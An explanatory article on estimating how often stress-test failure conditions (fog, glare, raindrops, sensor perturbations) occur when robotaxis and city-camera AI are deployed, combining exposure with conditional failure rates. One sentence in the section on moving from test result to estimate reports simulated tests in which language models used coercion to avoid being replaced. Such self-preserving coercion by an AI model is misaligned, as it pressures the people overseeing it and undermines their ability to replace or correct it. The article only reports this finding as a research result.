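# Estimating How Often Stress-Test Failure Conditions Occur When AI Systems Are Deployed in Cities

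## What a stress test measures and what a frequency estimate needs

A stress test deliberately gives an AI system difficult inputs or scenarios to identify the conditions in which it fails. Engineers who build AI for city streets run such tests because fog, low sun and dirty lenses are hard to collect on demand. A city authority or operator usually also needs to know how many failures to expect in a year of ordinary service. That number depends on how often each condition occurs in the city, which the stress test does not measure.

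A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver. It perceives the street through cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and software turns the sensor data into steering and braking. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to the sensor data, such as adding fog or blur to the camera image or deleting part of the lidar data. Most perturbations come in several strengths, or *severity levels*, often numbered from 1 to 5. These numbers have no physical unit, so fog at level 3 does not correspond to a specific visibility in metres unless someone has matched the two.

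Most of the evidence on this problem comes from automated driving, but the problem also arises with delivery robots on pavements, fixed cameras that count people and models that judge streets from photographs. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of models that combine images with text. Its list of things a city might monitor with these models includes waste bins, road signs, vegetation, sidewalks and construction sites. Misreading a bin matters less than misreading a pedestrian, but the frequency of both errors is calculated in the same way.

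### What the test finds

A road experiment illustrates the output of a stress test. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and lidar perturbations to recordings. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a public urban street at 20 km/h. With artificial sun glare in the camera image at intensity levels 3, 4 and 5, the car steered too little and drifted outward after roughly half the route. It completed the route with glare at level 2, and with artificial raindrops even at level 5.

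For this driving model, strong glare is a candidate *failure condition*, a state of the surroundings or the sensor in which the system fails markedly more often than normal. The car failed in three of its four glare runs, but this 75% depends on the order of the tests and is not a failure rate for driving on the street. Lambertenghi and colleagues began each perturbation at the highest severity and moved down only after a failure. They did this to concentrate on conditions that cause failures and to save expensive road time. If they had started at level 1 and worked upwards, the same car would have produced a different fraction.

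The experiment also doesn't quite yield a *conditional failure rate*, the share of cases in which the system fails when a given condition is present. A single run at each level can show that the car can fail there, but it can't distinguish a condition in which the car fails 40% of the time from one in which it fails 90% of the time. Measuring that rate requires repeating the run over many scenes. A stress test may therefore identify a failure condition without measuring its failure rate, so it helps to check which of the two a given study has done.

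Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how reliable the software will be in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and places its own method, which was tried on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot, in the assessment group. Dong, Huang and colleagues also note that the existing methods for testing deep learning that consider the distribution of inputs all aim to find failures. Most perturbation studies are debug testing, which over-represents failures by design when done well.

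### What the frequency estimate adds

A stress test does not measure *exposure*, which is how often the system meets a condition in deployment. Exposure can be expressed as a share of units or as a rate per unit, where the unit may be a kilometre, a trip, an hour, an image or a junction crossing. The choice of unit changes the answer. For example, if a robotaxi slows down in rain, rain accounts for a larger share of its hours than of its kilometres. The *deployment failure rate* is the number of failures per chosen unit over the whole mix of conditions the system meets.

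Two further terms, often confused, describe that mix. The *operational design domain* is the set of places, times and conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs or conditions it meets in use. A robotaxi's domain might include light rain and exclude dense fog, but only the profile shows whether light rain fills a tenth of its working hours or a hundredth. The car can also meet conditions outside its domain, such as fog that forms during a trip.

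In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine the operational profile with test results to estimate the probability that a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) gets the next random input wrong. In principle, this probability is the integral of the probability density of meeting each input, taken over all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Because nobody can check every possible input, they divide the space of inputs into small cells, estimate each cell's share of the operational profile and its failure rate, multiply the two, and add up the products. Their demonstration uses points on a square divided into 250 × 250 cells.

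For work on the street the cells can be much coarser, "dense fog" or "light rain", and the formula becomes:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c), summed over all conditions c

Here P(c) is the exposure to condition c, or how often it occurs, and P(failure | c) is the conditional failure rate, or how often the system fails under that condition. Their product is the share of all cases that are failures under c, and adding these products across conditions gives the total failure rate. This holds only if every case falls under exactly one condition. Rain at night must go into one entry of the list or have its own, because otherwise the sum counts its failures twice. Ordinary clear weather also needs an entry, because otherwise the total omits failures that happen for no visible reason.

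A stress test informs only the second factor. It would give the same results for a city with sixty foggy mornings a year as for one with none.

An invented example shows how much depends on the first factor. Suppose a robotaxi fails at a junction in 40% of crossings in dense fog, 2% in light rain and 0.1% in all other conditions. Dense fog is present for 0.1% of crossings and light rain for 10%.

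| Condition | Exposure | Conditional failure rate | Contribution to the total | Failures per 100,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04 percentage points | 40 |
| Light rain | 10% | 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 200 |
| Everything else | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points | 90 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.33% | 330 |

In the stress test, the system fails twenty times as often in fog as in rain. But in service, light rain causes five times as many failures as dense fog, and the rest of the year causes more than twice as many as dense fog. Halving the failure rate in light rain would therefore prevent 100 failures in 100,000 crossings, while eliminating every fog failure would prevent 40.

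The ranking is also fragile. If fog were present for 0.5% of crossings instead of 0.1%, it would draw level with rain, and at 1% it would cause twice as many failures. Few people could tell by impression whether their city has fog at one crossing in a thousand or one in a hundred, which is the reason for measuring it. (None of this says anything about harm. A failure in fog may well be worse than one in drizzle, and anyone who cares about injuries has to weight the failures by consequence as well.)

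### The equal weights inside an average score

Published robustness scores usually combine results from many perturbations into one number, which implicitly assumes an operational profile. The best-known template for these scores is ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 types of corruption at five severity levels, 75 versions in all. Its formal definition of robustness gives each corruption a probability that is supposed to approximate its real-world frequency. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) defines the same idea for video as expected accuracy over the real-world distribution of corruptions. In theory, this is the identity above, with correct answers in place of failures.

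The usual calculation omits the probabilities and takes a plain average over types and levels, which gives each of the *n* numbers averaged a weight of 1/*n*. With 15 types, each type gets 6.7% of the weight, about 67 times the exposure to dense fog in the example, and undisturbed images get none. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) objects that such metrics "assume equal likelihood and weighting between these conditions", although natural phenomena differ widely in frequency and consequence.

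The assumption can reverse a purchasing decision. A city might be choosing between the robotaxi in the table, system A, and a system B that fails in 10% of foggy crossings and 4% of rainy ones. If fog and rain are weighted equally, A fails 21% of the time and B 7%, which makes B look three times as good. If they are weighted by exposure, they cause 240 failures per 100,000 crossings for A and 410 for B, so the city should buy A if the two systems do equally well in everything else.

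Equal weights do not guarantee that each corruption has equal influence on the average score. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) reports that robustness to ImageNet-C as a whole correlates more closely with robustness to blur than with robustness to changes in brightness. Four of the 15 corruptions are blurs, and a model that handles one blur tends to handle the others, so the average counts that skill several times. Choosing which corruptions to include therefore also set their effective weights, probably unintentionally.

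Current work on city cameras continues this practice. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate the number of people in an image, ranks 23 corruptions by how much they worsen the count, averaging equally over 26 models, three severity levels and four datasets. Equal averaging is a reasonable way to keep one large dataset from dominating the result, and the ranking shows which corruption does the most damage when present. Cast shadow ranks last, with a mean degradation of 11.5%, but a camera over a public square may have shadows in view for much of every sunny day. Without data on how often each corruption occurs, we cannot tell whether cast shadow is the largest source of miscounts or a negligible one.

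The weight on a severity level can also be close to zero. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) applied 16 families of perturbation at 57 levels to street photographs and asked a vision-language model to rate the streets on twelve qualities, such as how safe or green they looked. Only 33 of the 57 levels matched conditions found in a large collection of real street images. Nine effects were larger than the score changes caused by reordering the questions. All nine occurred at the strongest level of their family, and none occurred at the 33 matched levels. A summary of only the clearest effects would therefore list only conditions that the model may almost never encounter. The milder effects still matter because they tend to shift scores in a consistent direction, and Tan points out that averaging over many images does not remove them.

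The share of foggy images in a test dataset can stand in for the system's exposure to fog only if the dataset is a random sample of what the system meets in use. Zhao and colleagues list this assumption when they estimate the profile from an existing dataset in their demonstration. They add that it may well fail, since developers normally balance their training data so that the model performs well in every category. A dataset with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy scenes would give the three conditions equal weight, however often each occurs in use.

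### From test result to estimate

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective paper on deployed AI systems and language models in particular, draw on findings from simulations and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into failing. They caution readers not to take these findings as "direct estimates of deployment prevalence", and they apply the same caution to simulated stress tests in which language models under pressure resorted to coercion to avoid being replaced. They still use the findings because a provoked failure reveals a plausible mechanism that ordinary evaluation may miss. Several of the indicators they propose for live systems are rates with a stated unit of exposure, such as the number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 uses of a software tool.

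That is a fair division of labour for the street as well. The stress test shows what to look for, and somebody then has to go and count it. Counting needs definitions first, because no observer on a pavement can record "level 3 fog". The work therefore runs in this order:

1. Run the stress test, establish which conditions make the system fail and how often it fails in each, and check the transfer assumption, that the artificial condition produces the same failure rate as the natural one.
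2. Define each failure condition so that a person or an instrument can count it.
3. Measure exposure, either by field sampling (observing places and times chosen by a stated rule) or from logged data, the records that deployed systems make in operation.
4. Use simulated traffic to estimate failures too rare to show up in either.
5. Combine exposure and conditional failure rates into a deployment failure rate, carrying the uncertainty of both.
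6. Compare the estimate with incidents in actual service, and look for failures in conditions that nobody thought to test.

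## Running a stress test that identifies real failure conditions

A stress test is useful for estimating frequency if it produces a failure rate under a stated condition and the rate for the same inputs undisturbed. The tester disturbs ordinary inputs in one way at several strengths and compares the results with those for the originals. Testing usually begins on recordings, because they are cheap and repeatable, and should end with the whole system in operation.

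The tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues used five types for their car: erratic steering at the start, too little steering in a bend, too much steering, leaving the road on a straight, and collision. Failure is less obvious for a camera that counts people, because its count is nearly always slightly wrong. Its operator has to set a threshold, such as an error of more than 20%. Without a threshold, the test yields an average error, which the operator can't multiply by exposure to get a number of failures.

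### Disturbing a recording

The base inputs limit what the result applies to. Lambertenghi and colleagues used one 128-second recording from a cloudy day, with 3,840 camera images and 640 lidar scans. Images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the recording holds far less information than 3,840 separate scenes. It can show how the driving software reacts on that street in cloudy weather, but not whether the software reacts the same way at a wide junction. A figure for a whole city requires base inputs from many streets.

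The tester then applies one perturbation at a time and checks that the original correct answer still applies. In *CrowdCC*, the benchmark for crowd-counting models, 7 of the 23 corruptions crop, warp or cover the image so that some people disappear from it. The benchmark subtracts those people (a median of 9.4% of the people in the original image) from the correct count, because otherwise a model would be penalized for missing people nobody could see. This is sensible for counting visible heads, but it would be wrong for a robotaxi, which should still stop for a pedestrian in the road who is hidden by mud on the lens.

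Severity levels can be compared safely only within one type of perturbation. *CrowdCC* grades each corruption from light to high, but two corruptions at the same level may not look equally strong or make counting equally hard. If a system fails in level 3 fog and passes in level 3 blur, that doesn't mean fog on the street is worse for it than blur. Comparing the two requires tying the levels to physical measurements, which is part of defining the conditions.

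The next step is to compare the software's output with and without the perturbation, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. For the camera, they measured the squared difference between the steering commands. For the lidar, they measured retention, the share of the originally detected objects that the software still detected. This method isolates the effect of the perturbation and needs no human labelling. But it assumes the original output is correct, so a parked car that the software misses both times counts as no change.

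A conditional failure rate should be calculated from the absolute number of failures under the condition, because the drop in accuracy alone can mislead. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary images to 75% on a harder set, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model A is more robust in the sense that it loses less accuracy, yet it fails in 25% of the hard cases and model B fails in 24%. The sum in the previous section uses only these two failure rates. The drop in accuracy shows whether the condition deserves its own row in the table.

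Percentage changes have a related weakness. In *CrowdCC*, the typical error on undisturbed images is about 8 people in one dataset and 63 in another, so the same increase in miscounted people gives a percentage change about eight times as large in the first.

Finally, the tester plots failures against severity to see which severity levels to count later in the city. If failures appear only at the top level, only that level needs counting. If they climb steadily from level 1, the milder levels need counting too, and may account for more of the total failures because they are often more common.

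Steering error doesn't always increase with the severity of a perturbation. On the recording, it clearly did for 32 of the camera perturbations in the study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, or roughly three quarters. Posterisation, which reduces the number of colours in the image, had little effect below the highest level, where its effect was large. Artificial lightning and a zigzag pattern drawn over the image increased the error most at medium levels, and an effect that reduces the scene to its outlines increased it less as the effect grew stronger.

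The road tests started at level 5 and went lower only after a failure. The car passed at level 5 with all three of these effects, so it never drove at the lower levels where the recording had predicted the most trouble. Starting at the highest level is therefore safe only for perturbations that cause more trouble as the level rises.

### Testing combinations

Fog often comes with low light, and rain with a dirty lens. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of perturbations. Three perturbations, each at six levels including "none", give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cases: one with no perturbation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. A fourth perturbation raises the total to 1,296.

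*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a way to run only part of this list. If perturbations act independently, the tester can predict the score for a combination by multiplying the scores for its parts. For example, if a model answers correctly in 90% of cases under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third, the predicted score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

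Independence is something to check, and the tests of pairs provide the means. For each pair at each severity, the tester compares the observed success rate r̂ with the predicted rate r and adds up the squared differences, scaled by the variation expected from chance:

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

Here N is the number of inputs in each test. If the sum is much larger than the number of tests, the perturbations interact, so the multiplication rule fails. The formula also needs a large enough N, which is about 900 for a predicted success rate of 99% under Arif and colleagues' rule.

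The multiplication rule needs a correction when the system already makes mistakes on clean inputs. One model in the study, an object detector for driving scenes, scores 82.2% on clean images. Two harmless perturbations would each leave that score unchanged, but multiplying the two scores would predict 68% for the pair because it counts the ordinary mistakes twice. Dividing the product by the clean score removes the double count.

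Where perturbations do interact, Arif and colleagues train a small statistical model on tests with one or two perturbations and use it to predict the results of tests with three or four. Across five tasks, its error on averaged scores stayed below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. That is accurate enough to find combinations worth testing properly, but much too coarse for a rate that enters the final sum directly, since an error of several percentage points would exceed the 0.1% and 2% failure rates in the earlier robotaxi example.

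A tester who can't run every combination might also search for the most informative ones. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) look for combinations that greatly reduce performance while the input still closely resembles the original. They tested an image classifier on all 1,296 combinations of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation, and found 27 with the best trade-offs between damage and resemblance. Eighteen of the 27 involved two or more perturbations under one measure of resemblance, and 23 did under another, so testing perturbations one at a time would have missed most of them.

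However, an altered image can resemble the original and still be rare in deployment. A slightly blurred and slightly pixelated photograph looks natural, but a given camera may never produce one. Searches that account for probability belong with the estimation of rare failures in simulated traffic. If a combination turns out to be a failure condition, someone has to measure how often its parts occur together. Multiplying their separate exposures would be wrong for fog and low sun, because both tend to occur in the morning.

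### From the recording to the moving car

In a moving car, a steering error changes the next image, so a small error may grow from frame to frame or the software may correct it. Tests on recordings can't show which will happen, because the next image is the same whatever the software does, so the whole system has to be tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran one of the few whole-system tests that use a real car and both kinds of sensor.

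The stress test covered two driving systems in the same Volkswagen. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other uses lidar to detect obstacles, and separate software plans a path around them. The site was a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane. The test used 72 perturbations, of which 41 altered the camera image and 31 altered the lidar data.

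A test on the vehicle's own computers came after the recording and before the road. To keep up with the sensors, the software has to apply each perturbation within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan. Five camera perturbations, including fog and rain, were too slow, so the car never drove with artificial fog in its camera images. Eleven lidar perturbations exceeded the limit at their slowest, and two detailed simulations of snow took more than 20 seconds per scan.

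To add fog and rain to the live lidar data, the team had to write simpler versions of these effects. They keep a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where a larger α means heavier fog or rain. At α = 0.02 per metre, for example, they keep 82% of the points at 10 metres but only 37% of those at 50 metres.

The results depend heavily on which fog model is used. On the same recording, with each model at its most damaging level, the software kept 52% of its original detections under the simple model and 73% and 87% under two more elaborate ones. When the simple fog was added to the live data, the car failed at every level tested. The other two models were too slow to test live. Anyone reporting that a system "fails in fog" should therefore name the fog model they used.

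The results on the recording predicted what happened on the road only to a limited extent. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They counted each perturbation at each severity as one case, and for some pairs of measures they also checked how many of the five worst cases on the recording were among the five worst on the road.

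| System | Measure on the recording | Outcome on the road | Spearman's ρ (95% interval) | Shared among the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mean squared steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | Mean squared steering error | Jerky steering | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.71) | |
| Camera | Largest steering deviation | Failure rate | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.64) | |
| Camera | Largest steering deviation | Jerky steering | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.67) | 1 of 5 |
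| Lidar | Lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61) | 2 of 5 |
| Lidar | Lost detections | Share of nearby vehicles detected | −0.10 (−0.42 to 0.21) | |
| Lidar | Position error of detections | Failure rate | 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.43) | |
| Lidar | Position error of detections | Distance from the normal path | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.44) | 1 of 5 |

The zero in the top row is less bad than it looks, because each case was run only once and so has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Far more than five camera cases failed, and they all tie at 100%, so the choice of the "five worst" on the road is largely arbitrary. The four camera perturbations with the highest average steering error on the recording all made the car fail at three or more levels.

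The recording was less reliable for the perturbations below these. Frosted-glass blur barely changed the steering commands on the recording, yet the car steered too sharply and failed at three levels. Artificial raindrops had more than three times the effect on the recording, but the car completed the route at the highest level. The lidar system showed the same pattern. Thinning out the lidar points removed up to about a third of its detections without stopping the car, while adding scattered false points left about 95% of detections intact but made the car fail at every level.

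Timing probably explains part of this. During the road tests, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the lidar system's view. Such a gap barely changes an average over all frames, but the planning software has to react to it. Perturbations with a large effect on a recording are good candidates for road tests, but a small effect is a poor reason to exclude one.

Simulator tests show a similar gap between perception and driving performance. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), random noise reduced the accuracy of a model that labels each part of a street image. Its score fell from 0.66 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. With the same kind of noise, separate driving models still completed 86% of their runs in one simulator and 98% in another. But in the first simulator, steering in the completed runs was many times more jittery than normal,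 so counting only completed runs would hide much of the effect.

As with glare, the share of failed runs across all the camera perturbations depends on the order of testing. Each perturbation had exactly one successful run, and about half of all runs failed. If the car had driven all five levels of every perturbation, and had passed at the milder levels it skipped, about a fifth of the runs would have failed. To get a conditional failure rate, the tester has to set the number of runs at each level in advance and complete them all, whatever the results.

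Failures also clustered at particular places. Many camera failures happened in the middle of the route, where the car came out of a bend and drifted towards parked cars, and one cluster of lidar collisions was near the start. The failure condition may therefore be "glare in a bend beside parked cars", not glare in general. The estimate would then need to count glare at such bends, because a city may have plenty of glare but few bends like this.

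### Comparing artificial and real conditions

All of these tests used artificial disturbances, which may not have the same effect as real conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues checked this directly on a small scale by driving the same camera system over the full route three times in each real condition. It completed all three runs in normal conditions and one of three on wet ground. It failed every run with mud or raindrops on the windscreen and every run with the sun shining into the camera.

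The raindrops are the most worrying case. The car had passed with artificial drops at the highest level, so a tester relying on that run would have ruled out raindrops as a failure condition. The artificial test was a single run on a shorter route that skipped the first 70 metres, and parked cars move from day to day, so the difference between artificial and real drops may not fully explain the different results. But the failures with real drops came 35% to 61% of the way along the full route, well past the skipped section.

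The car failed in both artificial and real glare, but in different ways. With artificial glare, it drifted outward about halfway along the shorter route. In real sun, it collided in all three runs. Two of those collisions happened around 60 metres from the start, on the stretch that the artificial test left out.

Three runs also leave the failure rate very uncertain. Even if the runs were independent, three failures in three runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval. Runs on the same street in the same weather are probably not independent, which would widen the range further.

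The same experiment shows how quickly a result can go out of date. After further training on artificially disturbed images, the driving model completed all 15 runs, including the 12 in bad conditions. Glare, mud and raindrops were failure conditions for the earlier version but may not be for the later one. However, three successes in a given condition are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 71%, by the same calculation as before.

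Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison using only images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, they tested many models that assign each pixel of a street image to a category such as road, car or person. They tested each model on images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and on real street images taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

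The correlation was 0.759 between the average over all artificial corruptions and the score on the real images. For individual conditions it varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A perturbation's name is weak evidence of which real condition it represents. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial fog scores accounted for only 12% of the variation between models' scores in real fog (the squared correlation), compared with 75% for snow.

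Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers don't need to collect images in bad weather. Their data support this for ranking models by overall robustness, but not for estimating how often a particular system fails in a particular condition. A correlation across models shows that the better models in one test tend to be the better models in the other, but the failure rates in the two tests can still be very different. For example, if three models fail in 5%, 10% and 15% of artificial fog scenes and in 40%, 50% and 60% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the artificial test underestimates every failure rate by a factor of at least four.

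A low correlation doesn't prove that the rates differ. If all the models performed about equally well, small chance differences could change their ranking while the average failure rate stayed the same. The study also covers only one severity level, chosen because researchers had previously judged level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, so the correlation at other levels is unknown.

Some of the agreement may come from general quality, since a better model tends to do better on every kind of image. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. After accounting for each model's accuracy on ordinary images, they found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) showed that the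 agreement also depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes. The average correlation with one natural test set was 0.757 when six corruptions came from six categories, and 0.695 when they came from only two. These figures describe older models that classified single objects, so they don't show how large the effect is in a current street system. But Agnihotri and colleagues report correlations between raw scores, which still include the influence of general quality.

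A proper check of the transfer assumption would compare failure rates in real fog and in added fog of the same density. The tester would drive the same system through the same junctions in both conditions, often enough to estimate each rate. The final calculation can correct for a difference between the rates only if someone has measured it.

### Causes and completeness

If testers run the same software on the same recorded images with and without added fog, the fog caused any difference in the output, provided that the software always gives the same output for the same input. The test establishes this only for that software version, those images and that method of adding fog.

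The claim is weaker on the road, because traffic, light and parked cars also change between runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues limited these changes by testing all the camera perturbations in quick succession on one day, and in the real-weather tests they alternated between the two versions of the model. It also helps to mix in runs without perturbations, because if the car sometimes fails in those, a single failure in artificial glare is little evidence that the glare caused it. Repeated failures with glare and repeated successes without it are good evidence that it did.

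Neither kind of test can show that natural glare has the same effect. They also can't show that glare caused a particular failure in deployment, because a dirty lens or an unusual parked lorry may have been present too.

No stress test can show that its list of failure conditions is complete, because it tries only the conditions somebody thought to include. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the *TESTNAV* search, which covers only the perturbations and levels that the user has defined. However many perturbations a system passes, the results put no upper limit on failures from other causes. The street in the road tests had no junctions or pedestrian crossings, so the full set of 72 perturbations could not reveal a failure that occurs only when someone steps off the kerb.

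The published lists differ widely. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include neither sun glare nor raindrops, and *CrowdCC* adds lens flare, a dirty lens and data lost in transmission. A tester who relied on ImageNet-C alone would never have tried glare, yet both artificial and real glare made the Volkswagen fail. Testing every condition on a list therefore doesn't justify setting the failure rate in the earlier table's "everything else" row to zero. That rate has to come from observing the system in ordinary operation.

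## Defining each condition so that it can be counted on the street

A severity level has no physical unit, so two programs can use the same number for very different fog. To count a failure condition, someone has to restate it as a physical quantity with a threshold, a minimum duration and a place. "Fog, severity 3" might become "visibility below 100 m for at least five minutes, measured at street level at the junction".

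### From fog severity to visibility

Fog is one of the easier conditions to convert, because many programs that add fog to street images use the same formula, Koschmieder's model of how fog hides distant objects. For each pixel, the program calculates:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, I is its brightness in the foggy image, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance to the object in metres. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets how quickly that share falls with distance. At β = 0.03 per metre, the camera receives 74% of the light from an object 10 m away, 22% at 50 m and 5% at 100 m. The rest of the pixel's brightness comes from the pale grey fog.

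Meteorological visibility, V, is the distance at which t falls to 0.05. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) both use this definition. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β, so β = 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 m. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre. The conversion also works for fixed cameras, and *Into the Fog* (2024) applies it to surveillance footage of a crowded square.

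Verbal severity levels are no more reliable than numbered ones. Fog with a visibility of 600 m is "heavy" in *SynFog* (2024), which follows a Chinese national standard, but would be "moderate" in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026). The densest fog in both datasets is much thinner than the mildest fog in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), which tests cameras and lidar at visibilities of 75 m and less.

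| Source | Levels, from thin to thick | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* | Light, moderate, heavy | 750–1,000 m, 500–750 m, 300–500 m |
| *SynFog* | Heavy, thick, dense | 600 m, 300 m, 150 m |
| *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* | Three levels without names | 75 m, 50 m, 30 m |

Redoing the conversion is worthwhile even when a study gives one. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) aims for a visibility of 100 m but calculates β as 0.0375 per metre instead of 0.030, which corresponds to 80 m. Counting the hours with visibility below 100 m would therefore include fog thinner than the fog tested. The same method estimates a pixel's distance from its height in the image, with zero at the bottom and 160 m at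 the top. If a lorry 10 m ahead reached halfway up the image, its upper edge would get the fog of an object 80 m away.

The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that A is constant across the image, which generally holds only in daylight. At night, headlamps and street lamps light the fog unevenly. A test that uses the formula therefore supports a failure rate only for daytime fog, and fog at night needs its own test and its own count. The formula describes visible light. Lambertenghi and colleagues added fog to live lidar data using the same exponential form, but their α sets the chance that a laser point survives, so 3/α does not give the visibility.

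### Threshold, duration and place

The threshold should come from the stress test. Suppose a robotaxi passes at β = 0.02 (150 m visibility) and often fails at β = 0.03 (100 m). Failures begin somewhere between the two, so it makes sense to count both the hours with visibility below 150 m and the hours below 100 m. If the counts are close, the exact threshold hardly matters. If the count below 150 m is much larger, another test at 120 m is worth running.

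A single threshold also groups together fog of very different densities. "Below 100 m" includes fog with 30 m visibility, in which the robotaxi may fail every time. Separate bands, such as 50–100 m and below 50 m, solve this if each has its own failure rate. Those rates are hard to check against natural fog because, as *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* points out, real driving datasets usually lack visibility measurements.

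Defining other weather conditions may require several quantities. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) uses a British standard for describing where automated vehicles can operate to define "heavy snow" as visibility of at most 500 m. A more detailed definition adds an illuminance of 1 to 2,000 lux and a reduction factor of 0.8 for the asphalt's grip. For heavy snow at night, the illuminance is instead less than 1 lux.

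These limits suit a simulator but would give wrong counts in a city. Fog also cuts visibility below 500 m, so the counting rule needs the words "while snow is falling". A street with working lamps is usually brighter than 1 lux, so the definition of night would exclude most of the snowy nights on which a robotaxi drives.

A minimum duration keeps one episode from being counted as several. Visibility that hovers around a 100 m threshold can cross it a dozen times in a morning. One workable rule is to start an episode after visibility has stayed below the threshold for five minutes and end it after ten minutes above.

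For brief conditions such as spray from a lorry, the minimum duration should reflect how long the system can safely go without detecting an object. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car's lidar scans the scene ten times a second, and its tracking software drops an object after nine missed scans in a row. A collision becomes unavoidable if braking then stops for about five more scans. The detector must therefore miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 scans, or for 1.4 seconds in total. Spray that hides the vehicle for half a second can't cause this crash, so counting every such moment would inflate the exposure estimate.

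Where visibility is measured matters because fog is local. Salay and colleagues suggest getting data on visibility, rain and sunlight from weather bureaus, and the nearest long record of visibility often comes from an airport. But airports usually lie on open ground at the edge of the city, while fog may collect along a river or in a low-lying district. An airport record also covers all 24 hours, and a fleet that works mostly in the afternoon will avoid much of the fog that forms around dawn.

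The error can go in either direction, so someone has to measure it. Suppose, as an invented example, that visibility at the airport is below 100 m in 0.5% of hours. A sensor at a city junction shows that the street is foggy in 30% of those hours and in 0.05% of the others. The exposure at the junction is then:

0.5% × 30% + 99.5% × 0.05% ≈ 0.20%

The airport record overstates the street's fog by a factor of 2.5. It also misses the quarter of street fog that occurs while the airport is clear. In the robotaxi example from the first section, fog and light rain are equally important at a fog exposure of 0.5%, but at 0.2% fog causes 80 failures per 100,000 crossings and rain causes 200. The choice of weather station could therefore change which problem the operator fixes first. The correction is uncertain because 0.5% of a year is only about 44 hours, probably spread over a handful of mornings.

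### The unit of exposure

A condition can look rare or routine depending on the unit used to count it. Salay and colleagues assume that their car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction and that junctions are 500 m apart. At 40 km/h and ten scans a second, the car moves 1.11 m between scans, so it meets a stopped vehicle about once every 450 scans. The other rows follow from the same assumptions.

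| Unit | Encounters with a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| Lidar scan | 0.0022 (0.22%) |
| Kilometre | 2 |
| Hour of driving | 80 |
| Trip of 5 km | 10 |
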